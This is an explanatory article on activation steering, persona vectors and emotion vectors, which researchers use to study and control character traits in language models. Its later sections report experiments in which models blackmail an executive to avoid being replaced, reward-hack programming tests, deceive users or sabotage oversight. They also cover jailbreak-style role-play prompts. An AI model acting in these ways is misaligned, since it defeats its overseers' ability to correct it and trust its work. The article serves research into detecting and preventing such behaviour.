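# Activation steering and the control of character traits in language models

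## How activation steering works and what it means for a trait to be a direction

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs. It alters the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it turns input text into output text, without changing its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Researchers first used it to change the topic or mood of a model's writing. Much of the later work deals with character, including whether a model flatters its users, makes things up or keeps to the role of a helpful assistant.

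Activation steering relies on the idea that a trait such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, so that moving the activity along that direction increases or decreases the trait. How far this idea holds determines what steering can do.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Software splits the input into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one. At this stage, the list for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about money. The model then passes the lists through a stack of layers, which adjust each list based on the words around it. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token, adds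 it to the end of the input, and repeats the process.

Each layer of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from other positions in the text, and the second works on each position separately. Each part reads the current list of numbers for each position, computes an update and adds it to the list. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

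An activation is the content of the model's residual stream at one layer and one word position. In GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, it is a list of 1,600 numbers, and in the largest models the list can contain tens of thousands. Steering works because the stream is a sum to which each layer adds its output. A researcher can add another list of numbers partway through the model, and the later layers process it along with everything else.

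Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 1,600 numbers fix a point in a space with 1,600 axes. Nobody can picture that space, but the same arithmetic applies. A direction in it is a fixed pattern of proportions across all the numbers, such as "three parts of the first for every four parts of the second". A sycophancy direction will usually involve nearly all of the numbers, a little each, rather than just one.

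### Finding a direction and moving along it

The usual way to find a trait's direction is to subtract one average from another:

v = (mean activation over responses that express the trait) − (mean activation over responses that do not)

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) obtains the two groups of responses by instructing the same model to show the trait and then to avoid it. It averages the activations over all the tokens of each response, and then over the responses in each group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that software can carry out the process from a plain-language description of the trait. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share, such as language and subject matter, but not incidental differences between them. If the sycophantic responses also happen to be longer, v will include some of the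 difference between long and short responses.

Dividing v by its length gives a direction u of length 1. Multiplying an activation h by u entry by entry and adding the products gives a number, h·u, called the projection of h onto u. It measures how far the activation extends along the direction.

In an imaginary model, each activation holds only two numbers. The mean activation is (4, 3) over sycophantic responses and (1, −1) over the others. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). Partway through an answer, the model's activation is (2, 1), and its projection onto that direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The sycophantic mean projects to 4.8 and the other mean to −0.2, so this activation's projection lies between those of the two means.

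| Operation | Formula | Result for (2, 1) | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 units of the direction | h + αu, with α = 5 | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Remove the direction | h − (h·u)u | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Cap at a minimum of 3 | h + max(0, τ − h·u)u, with τ = 3 | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 |

Here α is the steering strength, and a negative α suppresses the trait. Adding 5 times the unit direction u is the same as adding 1 times the raw difference v, so a reported strength is hard to interpret without the vector's length. Adding the vector also moved the example to 7, well past the average of 4.8 for sycophantic responses. Strong steering can push a model into states it rarely or never reaches on its own, which may be partly why text quality falls as the strength increases.

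Adding a vector shifts every activation by the same amount, while capping changes only those whose projection falls below a set minimum. A minimum of 3 leaves an activation of (5, 5) unchanged, because its projection is already 7. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced capping in *The Assistant Axis* to keep models close to their default assistant character. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), they set the minimum at the 25th percentile of the projections in their calibration data. For an unwanted trait, capping uses a maximum instead.

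### How the technique developed

Researchers were already doing this kind of arithmetic in the 2010s, before today's chatbots. They found that adding and subtracting the lists of numbers that represent words produces rough analogies ("king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen"), and that shifting an image generator's internal numbers along one direction adds a smile to a face. Early attempts to do something similar with language models used a separate classifier for each attribute or a new optimisation run for each vector.

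In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) replaced the optimisation with activation addition, a method that needs only two prompts. They ran GPT-2-XL on "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it while the model continued some other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A vector for weddings, added at the best layer, put wedding words into more than 90% of outputs, against about 2% without it. Other effects were smaller. In a Llama 3 model, for example, the technique lowered an automated toxicity score only from 0.114 to 0.108.

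Later in 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues gave equal weight to reading and controlling a model's activations in *Representation Engineering*. They tested Llama 2 chat models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Under the standard scoring, which selects the answer with the highest probability under the model, the largest model's accuracy was 29.9%. When the researchers instead chose the answer whose activations had the highest projection onto a truthfulness direction taken from the same model, accuracy rose to 69.8%. The activations evidently contained information that the model's answers did not reflect.

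Most work on character traits descends directly from contrastive activation addition, which appeared at the end of 2023. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds of multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared twice, once ending in the answer letter that showed the behaviour and once in the letter that showed its opposite. The vector was the mean difference in activations between the two versions. In the paper's best-known example, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. The model calls this a great idea when the sycophancy vector is added and recommends a balanced diet when it is subtracted.

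The average effects are less consistent than the example. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction from developers) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the average probability of its matching answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it. Persona vectors, the best-known tool for steering character, use the same subtraction on open-ended responses.

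### Three claims inside "traits are linear"

Activation steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activations. The design of transformers gives some reason to expect this. Much of a transformer's arithmetic is linear, which makes directions easy to write and read. Its layers also regularly rescale activations, so information stored in an activation's direction survives better than information stored in its length. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Much of the work they reviewed relies on the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it.

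The strong version is that every concept a model uses is a direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) judges this almost certainly false. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is that only some concepts need be directions. It is hard to refute, because a defender can say that any counterexample is not one of those concepts. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to name the model, layer, concept and body of text each time, so that the claim can be refuted if it is wrong. An example is "Sycophancy is a direction at layer 15 of this model, on prompts like these."

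Formal results explaining why linear structure should arise apply to a model's final layer, but researchers mostly find the clearest directions and the most effective steering in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

Even a claim about one trait in one model runs together three others, and each needs evidence of its own.

The least demanding claim is that researchers can use the direction as a probe to read the trait: the projection rises and falls with how much of the trait a response shows. The evidence is a correlation, preferably on text that wasn't used to find the direction. A poor correlation is ambiguous, because the model may encode the trait in different terms from the ones researchers tested. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, for example, probes for black and white pieces were right only 62% to 75% of the time, but probes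 for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% accuracy.

A probe can read a trait perfectly from a direction even when steering along that direction does nothing, because an activation can carry information that no later layer uses. Zou and colleagues warned of this in 2023 and set out which experiment supports which conclusion. Adding or subtracting the direction shows whether it can cause the behaviour. Removing it shows whether the behaviour depends on it, and putting it back after removal shows whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. A study that only adds a vector can therefore show that the direction influences the model, but not that the model relies on it when nobody intervenes.

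*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) also gives a mathematical reason to keep reading and pushing separate. A probe is a rule for turning an activation into a number, whereas a steering vector is a displacement from one activation to another, so they respond differently to a change of units. Suppose the first number in the example above is recorded in units half the size, which doubles its value. The difference between the means goes from (3, 4) to (6, 4). Keeping the probe's readings the same requires halving its first weight, so its weights go from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.8). The two lists no longer point the same way, although the model hasn't changed. Evidence that a probe works is therefore not automatically evidence that the corresponding steering vector works, or vice versa.

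The strongest claim is that directions can be combined without affecting each other, so that a developer could reduce flattery and increase candour without changing anything else. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of a linearly represented attribute, requiring that a move along one attribute's direction leave the probabilities of the other attributes unchanged.

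A two-dimensional example shows how that fails. Suppose talkativeness lies along (1, 0) in the imaginary model. The activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2 on it. Adding 5 units of sycophancy moves the activation to (5, 5), which also raises the talkativeness projection to 5. Only a trait at a right angle to sycophancy keeps the same projection. For a trait along (0.8, −0.6), it is 1 before and after. Something similar happens in real models. Braun cites a finding that steering towards positive sentiment also made models refuse fewer harmful requests.

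An angle near 90 degrees between the vectors for warmth and honesty is weak evidence that the model keeps the two traits separate, because even random directions are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. The later layers are also not purely linear, so the effects of two perpendicular vectors can still interfere there. A better test is to steer with both vectors at once and score both traits. Zeng and colleagues did this for 171 pairs of traits and sorted the results by whether both traits appeared, one suppressed the other, or both collapsed.

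### Traits and values

Even if all three claims held for warmth in some model, a developer would not know what the model does when warmth is irrelevant. A trait is a tendency in how a model behaves, averaged over many situations, whereas a value is what the model's choices consistently promote or protect, including when goals conflict and when its tone changes.

A customer-service model whose task is to close complaints might be patient and friendly in nearly every exchange. It would score high on warmth, and steering could make it warmer still. If a refund failed shortly before a complaint's deadline, the same model might kindly tell the customer that the money was on its way, then close the complaint. It would still be warm, but it would have lied to finish its task at the customer's expense. A direction found by comparing warm responses with cold ones captures the difference between warmth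 and coldness. Because a model can tell this lie warmly or coldly, that direction need not capture its willingness to put the task ahead of the customer.

Honesty raises the same difficulty as warmth. Zou and colleagues gave a chat model the part of a student who has secretly thrown away the teacher's gradebook and must report a grade from memory. The model said it would admit to its D−. When asked what it would do if it had to avoid a bad grade, it said it would claim a B+ and added that this was a lie. Such a model would look honest if its score were averaged over questions with little at stake. To learn what it values, an experimenter has to vary the stakes, the goal and the tone, and check whether its choice stays the same.

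Researchers who agree on how steering works disagree about what trait directions are useful for. The most optimistic think character traits are directions that developers can find, monitor and set. Critics argue that steering changes a model's behaviour without changing what causes it, so the cause remains when the steering stops or the situation changes. Others would use the directions mainly to measure what training has done to a model, and use other methods to change the model.

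## The case that character traits are directions that can be set

When Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023, they suspected that it could change more than a model's wording and "adjust the goals being pursued by a network" while the network was running. Part of their evidence came from their earlier work on a small network that guided a simulated mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Subtracting a "cheese vector" from the network's activations made the mouse ignore the cheese, and adding a "top-right vector" drew it to the top-right corner of the maze. Applying both changes at once had both effects. The mouse could still navigate the maze after these changes.

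Researchers had reason to expect something similar in language models, because training may leave a network with several goals instead of a single overriding one. The weights hold all of these goals, but which one is active depends on the situation, and information about the situation is in the activations. Editing the activations might therefore make it possible to choose the goal.

For a "be helpful" vector to work in this way, the weights must already contain a mechanism that makes the network act helpfully. Some direction must engage that mechanism without disturbing much else, and researchers must find two inputs whose activations differ mainly along that direction. Steering could then only select motives the model already has, so Alex Turner, who led the work, did not expect it to replace training. The group proposed a test in which a model is told to keep a secret from anyone who lacks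 a password. After checking that it does, researchers would see whether an "I can't keep secrets" vector makes it give secrets away in a range of situations. Turner estimated a 65% chance that a competent team could achieve this within eight months. He and his colleagues conceded that steering might offer only "cute but relatively unimportant stylistic modifications".

### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) turned the suggestion into a procedure for any trait that a developer can define. The company describes shaping a model's character as "more of an art than a science" and offers persona vectors as a more precise tool because they "control" a model's character traits. Its researchers worked with two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with roughly seven and eight billion weights. They concentrated on "evil", sycophancy and hallucination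 (a tendency to make things up), and ran further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

Software takes a trait's name and description and writes prompts that draw out opposite behaviours, such as evil and non-evil responses. It then takes the usual difference between the average activations for the two behaviours. Earlier methods needed people to devise the contrasting examples, which limited how many traits they could cover.

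The researchers checked that each vector matched its name by adding it while the model was answering. The model began to write about unethical acts with the evil vector, flattered the user with the sycophancy vector, and invented information with the hallucination vector. Anthropic concluded that there is a "cause-and-effect relation" between the vector and the character the model expresses. The experiment supports this conclusion if it means only that the vector can produce the trait.

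The researchers also used the vectors as probes. They combined various questions with system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. They measured the projection onto the trait's vector before the model had written any of its response, and it was higher when the response went on to show the trait. A developer could use these readings to notice a model drifting during a long conversation, and a user who saw a high sycophancy reading would know that the model might not be answering candidly. The test was fairly easy, though, because when a system prompt asks for evil behaviour, some of the projection may reflect that instruction and not the response to come.

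### Preventative steering and the choice of training data

Character also changes during training, often in ways nobody intended. To study this, the researchers built datasets that give models bad traits. Models trained on one of these, a set of maths questions with wrong answers, became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination.

The researchers first tried to reverse the change in character after training by subtracting the unwanted trait's vector whenever the model ran. This worked, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a common benchmark of general knowledge. The score may have dropped because subtraction shifts activations even when the trait has nothing to do with the question.

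The researchers then tried adding the unwanted vector during training, a method called preventative steering that Anthropic compares to a vaccine. Training adjusts a model's weights so that its outputs come closer to the examples. Suppose that matching a set of flattering examples takes a projection of 5 on the sycophancy direction, while the model's usual projection is 2. Ordinary training would change the weights until they supplied the missing 3. If the researchers add those 3 units themselves, the weights don't need to change, and the projection returns to 2 when the vector is removed. Real training changes far more than one number, but the example illustrates Anthropic's explanation that the added vector spares the model "the pressure" to adjust its personality.

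Models trained with preventative steering kept their good behaviour, even on training data that would otherwise have given them bad traits. Their MMLU scores fell little or not at all.

This result supports the optimistic view more strongly than subtraction does. The finished model runs without steering, so whatever good behaviour it has is in its weights. The experiment also tests whether the direction is related to how training changes character. If the sycophancy vector captured only the vocabulary of flattery, it would be unlikely to stop a model from learning sycophancy from bad maths.

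The vectors can also help predict how a dataset will affect a trait before anyone trains a model on it. The researchers estimated how much each training example would increase a given trait, which they call the projection difference. They did this for LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models, and then trained models on the highest-scoring examples, the lowest-scoring examples and a random selection. Models trained on the high-scoring examples showed more of the trait than those trained on the random selection, and models trained on the low-scoring examples typically showed less.

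The pattern held even after a language model had filtered out the examples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining examples would be hard for a human reviewer to spot. For example, requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination.

This is probably the best evidence in Anthropic's article, because the researchers had not written the conversations and the vectors predicted the outcome of ordinary training, without any steering. But it comes from two small models and a handful of traits.

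### A shared direction in emergent misalignment

The maths dataset is one example of a wider phenomenon, which Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. In 2025 they fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course.

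Emergent misalignment is a useful test of the idea that character has a few settings. Training a model on bad medical advice, bad financial advice or bad code can produce it. If each kind of data damages the model differently, a developer would need a separate direction for each, but if the damage is always the same, one direction could be enough to detect and correct it.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that the direction for emergent misalignment is largely the same across models trained on different data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a concurrent paper from OpenAI, describes the Soligo team's method. The team subtracted a misaligned model's mean activation over aligned answers from its mean over misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to a well-behaved model made it misaligned, and removing the direction from many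 different misaligned models made them better behaved. Directions from models with different training data mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at a right angle.

That figure appears in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which also reports limits to the agreement. Li's group extracted directions from 32-billion-parameter models trained on more varied data. In Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost at a right angle, with a similarity of −0.04. In a Qwen model, rewriting the medical advice as code produced a direction with a similarity of only 0.46 to the original. When the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice,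 its rate of misaligned answers rose. The directions that agreed all came from advice or ordinary chat data.

Li and colleagues conclude that no general misalignment direction transfers across models. That seems right for directions found by subtracting averages, which also capture incidental differences. A model trained on code may differ from one trained on advice in many ways besides how malicious it is. The directions may still share a component that the subtraction obscures.

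Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's commercial models, with a method that can pick out such a component. They produced 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and trained versions of the model on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They trained other versions on secure or insecure code. Every set of wrong answers, as well as the insecure code, made the model misaligned on 44 unrelated test prompts, while the correct answers and secure code did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice proposed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

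To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This method breaks each activation into parts called features, each with its own direction, without anyone specifying which concepts to look for. Of the 2.1 million features in their autoencoder, they kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They steered GPT-4o with each one and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

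The most powerful of the ten responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, including war criminals and fictional villains, and to prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards by giving it a role to play. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the models with bad training. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the plainest statement of the optimistic view, that the company could change how well a model behaved "just by directly increasing or decreasing this pattern's activity".

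The rise in this feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, including the models trained on insecure code. The researchers had chosen the feature partly for how much it rose in misaligned models, so this separation is weaker evidence than two other results. The feature's activity increased when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The activity also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model also scored 0% on the main test, but in further tests it was more likely to deceive users and to sabotage oversight.

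Wang and colleagues attribute all this to the characters in a model's original training text. A model that learns to predict novels, forums and interviews learns to imitate many kinds of people, some of them malicious. Further training on bad advice makes bad advice more likely, and making a malicious persona more active is an easy way to do that. The persona includes many other behaviours, so the model's behaviour also changes on subjects far from the training. Some of the group's reasoning models even produced the phrase "bad boy persona" while working through a problem. OpenAI suggests that developers ask what sort of person would excel at a training task, and how that person would behave in other situations.

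The same studies show that misalignment takes more than one form. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. None of the badly trained models matched the effects of any single feature. Steering away from the toxic persona almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. OpenAI concedes that adding one vector can be a "blunt instrument", since steering strong enough to cause misalignment sometimes left responses incoherent or cut them short.

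OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examines features whose activity fell during the training that made models misaligned. One of them, the "assistant persona" feature, is most active at the marker that opens every assistant response, and in web text it is active on clear, practical explanations. Steering towards this feature brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. No other feature realigned them as well without making them less coherent.

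Steering away from many of the features that best restored good behaviour did little to create bad behaviour, whereas the toxic and sarcastic features worked in both directions. So good and bad character are not simply opposite ends of a single direction. Developers can strengthen the good features as well as suppress the bad ones, and strengthening the good ones worked better in these tests.

Later work has found similar features outside OpenAI. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62% in well-behaved models, and lowered it almost to the normal rate in misaligned ones. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

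Nadaf tested whether training needs such a structure to make a model misaligned. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as careful. Because the text was identical, the difference in activations could not come from its length or subject. This produced a set of four directions in each of four unrelated domains, and the sets overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would. Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout training on bad data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model, which had not been trained on the bad data, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

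Anthropic prevented bad traits by adding a direction during training, while Nadaf prevented them by removing directions. Both methods keep training from building the directions into the weights. The weights don't have to change to supply a direction that has already been added, and changing them to produce directions that are removed at every step has no benefit. Removal had a serious drawback, though, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour that the data was meant to teach. Nadaf's results come from a single model and concern a group of directions rather than one.

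### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers had deliberately made to behave badly, and the bad behaviour consisted of giving nasty answers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, in situations where it had to choose what to do.

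The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each emotion, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, without using the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. Finally, they removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues, to reduce the influence of anything unrelated to emotion.

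The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reports taking Tylenol, and only the dose changes. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, the projection onto the "afraid" vector rises and the projection onto the "calm" vector falls. Sofroniew's group calls these patterns functional emotions because they influence behaviour, but does not claim that the model feels anything. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses simple averages of word vectors to reproduce much of the success in reading emotions from stories, and so offers a more modest reading of part of the evidence.

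The first steering experiment dealt with preferences. The researchers listed 64 activities, such as "be trusted with something important to someone" and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings". They asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders, and turned the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted scored 2,465 and defrauding the elderly scored 583. Activities that produced a high projection onto the "blissful" vector tended to score well (correlation 0.71), and those that produced a high projection onto "hostile" tended to score badly (−0.74).

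They then steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities, but not the other half. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a 212-point gain turns an even contest into one that the favoured side wins about 77% of the time. The added vector was large, at half the length of a typical activation.

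Across the 35 emotions tested, the vectors that best predicted the model's preferences also tended to change them most when used for steering, with a correlation of 0.85. This is some of the best evidence that the vectors capture something the model uses.

In the next experiment, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The company's messages showed that another AI system was about to replace Alex and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the finished model recognised the scenario as a test too often to attempt blackmail. Without steering, the snapshot blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. The paper gives this figure for this scenario alone, but Anthropic's shorter account, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives it for a suite of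 similar scenarios.

Another set of tests used seven programming tasks that had no honest solution. In one, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The lists in the tests increased in regular steps, so a formula could produce the right totals without adding up the numbers. A program that used the formula would pass the tests but fail on many other lists. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the program satisfies the measure of success while defeating its purpose.

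Both experiments used the vectors for "desperate" and "calm". The table shows the effect of a vector only 5% as long as a typical activation.

| Steering | Blackmail in the replacement scenario | Reward hacking on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

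Stronger steering had similar effects across all seven programming tasks. As the researchers moved from strongly suppressing "desperate" to strongly adding it, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70%. When they did the same with "calm", the rate fell from about 65% to about 10%.

The model's writing did not always show the influence of these vectors. When the researchers suppressed "calm", the output included capitals and questions about whether the model was supposed to cheat. When they added "desperate", the model cheated just as readily, but its reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, which gave a reader no warning. Anthropic therefore proposes monitoring the vectors themselves, so that a spike in "desperate" or "panicked" could prompt closer scrutiny of the model's output.

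A developer could not have predicted the effects of other emotion vectors from their names. Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, which peaked at a strength of 0.025 and then declined. At high strength the model still misbehaved, emailing news of the affair to the entire company and so destroying its own leverage. Suppressing "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model then justified its plan with confidence and few moral reservations. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Sofroniew and colleagues also point out that emotions are not the only causes of blackmail or reward hacking.

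Steering caused a different problem with sycophancy. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more willing to go along with users' mistaken beliefs, and steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict the future. Without steering, the model politely explains how coincidences can mislead people. With "loving" added, it calls the paintings a profound gift, and with "loving" subtracted, it rejects the belief more bluntly. The researchers want the model to disagree honestly but warmly, as a trusted adviser would. Steering along any one of these directions replaces one fault with the other, so they suggest aiming for a balance of emotions or training the model to be warm without being sycophantic.

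Developers already change these traits when they post-train a model, whether or not they mean to. The researchers found that post-training made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active in Sonnet 4.5, and vectors such as "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. The shift was similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts. Anthropic suggests that developers could make such changes on purpose, for instance by teaching models not to associate failing software tests with desperation, or by choosing early training text that shows people staying composed under pressure. It warns against simply training a model not to express emotion, which might teach it to hide its internal state.

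### From changing behaviour to controlling values

Together, these studies support the claim that, for some traits in some models, researchers can find directions that predict behaviour, change it when used for steering, and shift when training alters the model's character. The agreement among these findings is the main reason to take Turner's original suggestion seriously, because a direction could easily have predicted behaviour but been useless for steering, or worked for steering but been unrelated to anything that training does.

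But his suggestion was about goals, and the studies measured behaviour. Control of a value would have to hold when the goal, the stakes and the tone change. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which compares language models with Aristotle's idea of a settled disposition, makes a similar distinction. It describes the evidence from Claude as being about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

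The preference experiment comes close because it involves choices. But the researchers added the vector only while the model was reading about certain activities. That could make those activities more attractive without changing what the model looks for in an activity, much as good lighting can make a house more appealing to a buyer whose taste hasn't changed.

Preventative steering comes close in another way, since its effect remains in the weights after the steering stops. It shows that a developer can protect a character the model already has. Giving a model a value it lacks is a different task, which Turner himself expected to require training.

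A defender of the optimistic view could reply that a value is just a reliable pattern of choices. If so, a vector that moved a model's choices in the right direction across enough varied situations would control the value. This reply is reasonable, and experiments can test whether a vector does this. The results for the "calm" vector already provide a small test. It reduced blackmail and cheating, as a commitment to treating people honestly would. But it also made the model more willing to tell users what they wanted to hear, whereas a commitment to honesty would have made it less willing.

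## The case that steering moves behaviour without reaching its cause

Critics of steering would expect the "calm" vector's mixed record. They accept that adding a vector can change what a model does, but doubt that the vector matches whatever determines the model's behaviour without steering. Their argument has four steps.

1. Researchers find a direction by comparing examples they have labelled, such as stories about desperate characters and stories about other characters.
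2. The comparison captures everything that differs between the groups. Desperate characters feel desperate, but they also tend to be short of time and options.
3. Adding the direction changes behaviour if later layers respond to any of these differences, or if the direction simply makes certain words more likely.
4. A change in behaviour therefore does not show which difference the model responded to, or that the model was using it before anyone intervened.

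If the critics are right, steering works while the direction is correlated with the real cause of the behaviour, and fails or backfires when that correlation breaks down. This is most likely to happen in unusual situations, where developers most need a safeguard.

Few researchers would dispute the second step. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), which proposes a replacement for simple subtraction, warns that incidental differences can remain even when researchers balance their examples carefully. Sofroniew and colleagues think their emotion vectors probably still contain some such differences.

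In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) gave language models pairs of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. A small Llama model's accuracy on valid inferences was misleading because the model almost always answered that the second statement followed. It got nearly all the valid inferences right but all 4,957 contradictions wrong, including the step from "Alice is married to Bob" to "Alice is married to Alice".

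The researchers subtracted the mean activation over failures from the mean over successes and added the resulting vector while the model worked on the contradictions. Accuracy rose to 100%. They then added the same vector on problems that the model already solved, and accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now called 298 valid inferences contradictions. The correct answer to the problems it had been failing was always "contradiction", so the vector had captured that answer rather than the reasoning behind it.

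Yuan and Vlachos steered in the model's late layers, where activations are already close to the output. Researchers usually apply trait vectors in the middle layers, so a trait vector is less likely to fail in such a crude way. But the experiment shows that a vector can succeed on every target problem and still have nothing to do with the ability it seems to restore.

The gap between reading and steering also appears in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026). The paper tested seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model answer correctly more often, including a probe's weights and the difference between the mean activations for successful and unsuccessful answers. The model's outputs changed, but none of the seven consistently improved success on new questions. One steering method, trained by trial and error, scored higher during training but did no better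 than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks.

### Emotions or situations

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at the University of Cambridge, applies this argument to emotion vectors in Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave this model only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Her evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety. She sets out two hypotheses, either of which could explain why steering with emotion vectors works.

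According to the functional-emotions hypothesis, the model has internal states that function in some ways like emotions. A state resembling desperation would narrow the options the model considers and make it favour extreme measures. If so, the "desperate" vector identifies the cause of that behaviour, and a developer can make the model safer by limiting that state.

Under the situational-contexts hypothesis, the model represents how tight its constraints are, how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone, then continues the pattern it learned from its training text. In that text, agents who run out of options take extreme measures, and agents who break a rule while someone is watching cover their tracks. People use emotional language to describe such situations, so a vector derived from emotional stories will overlap with the model's representation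 of the situation.

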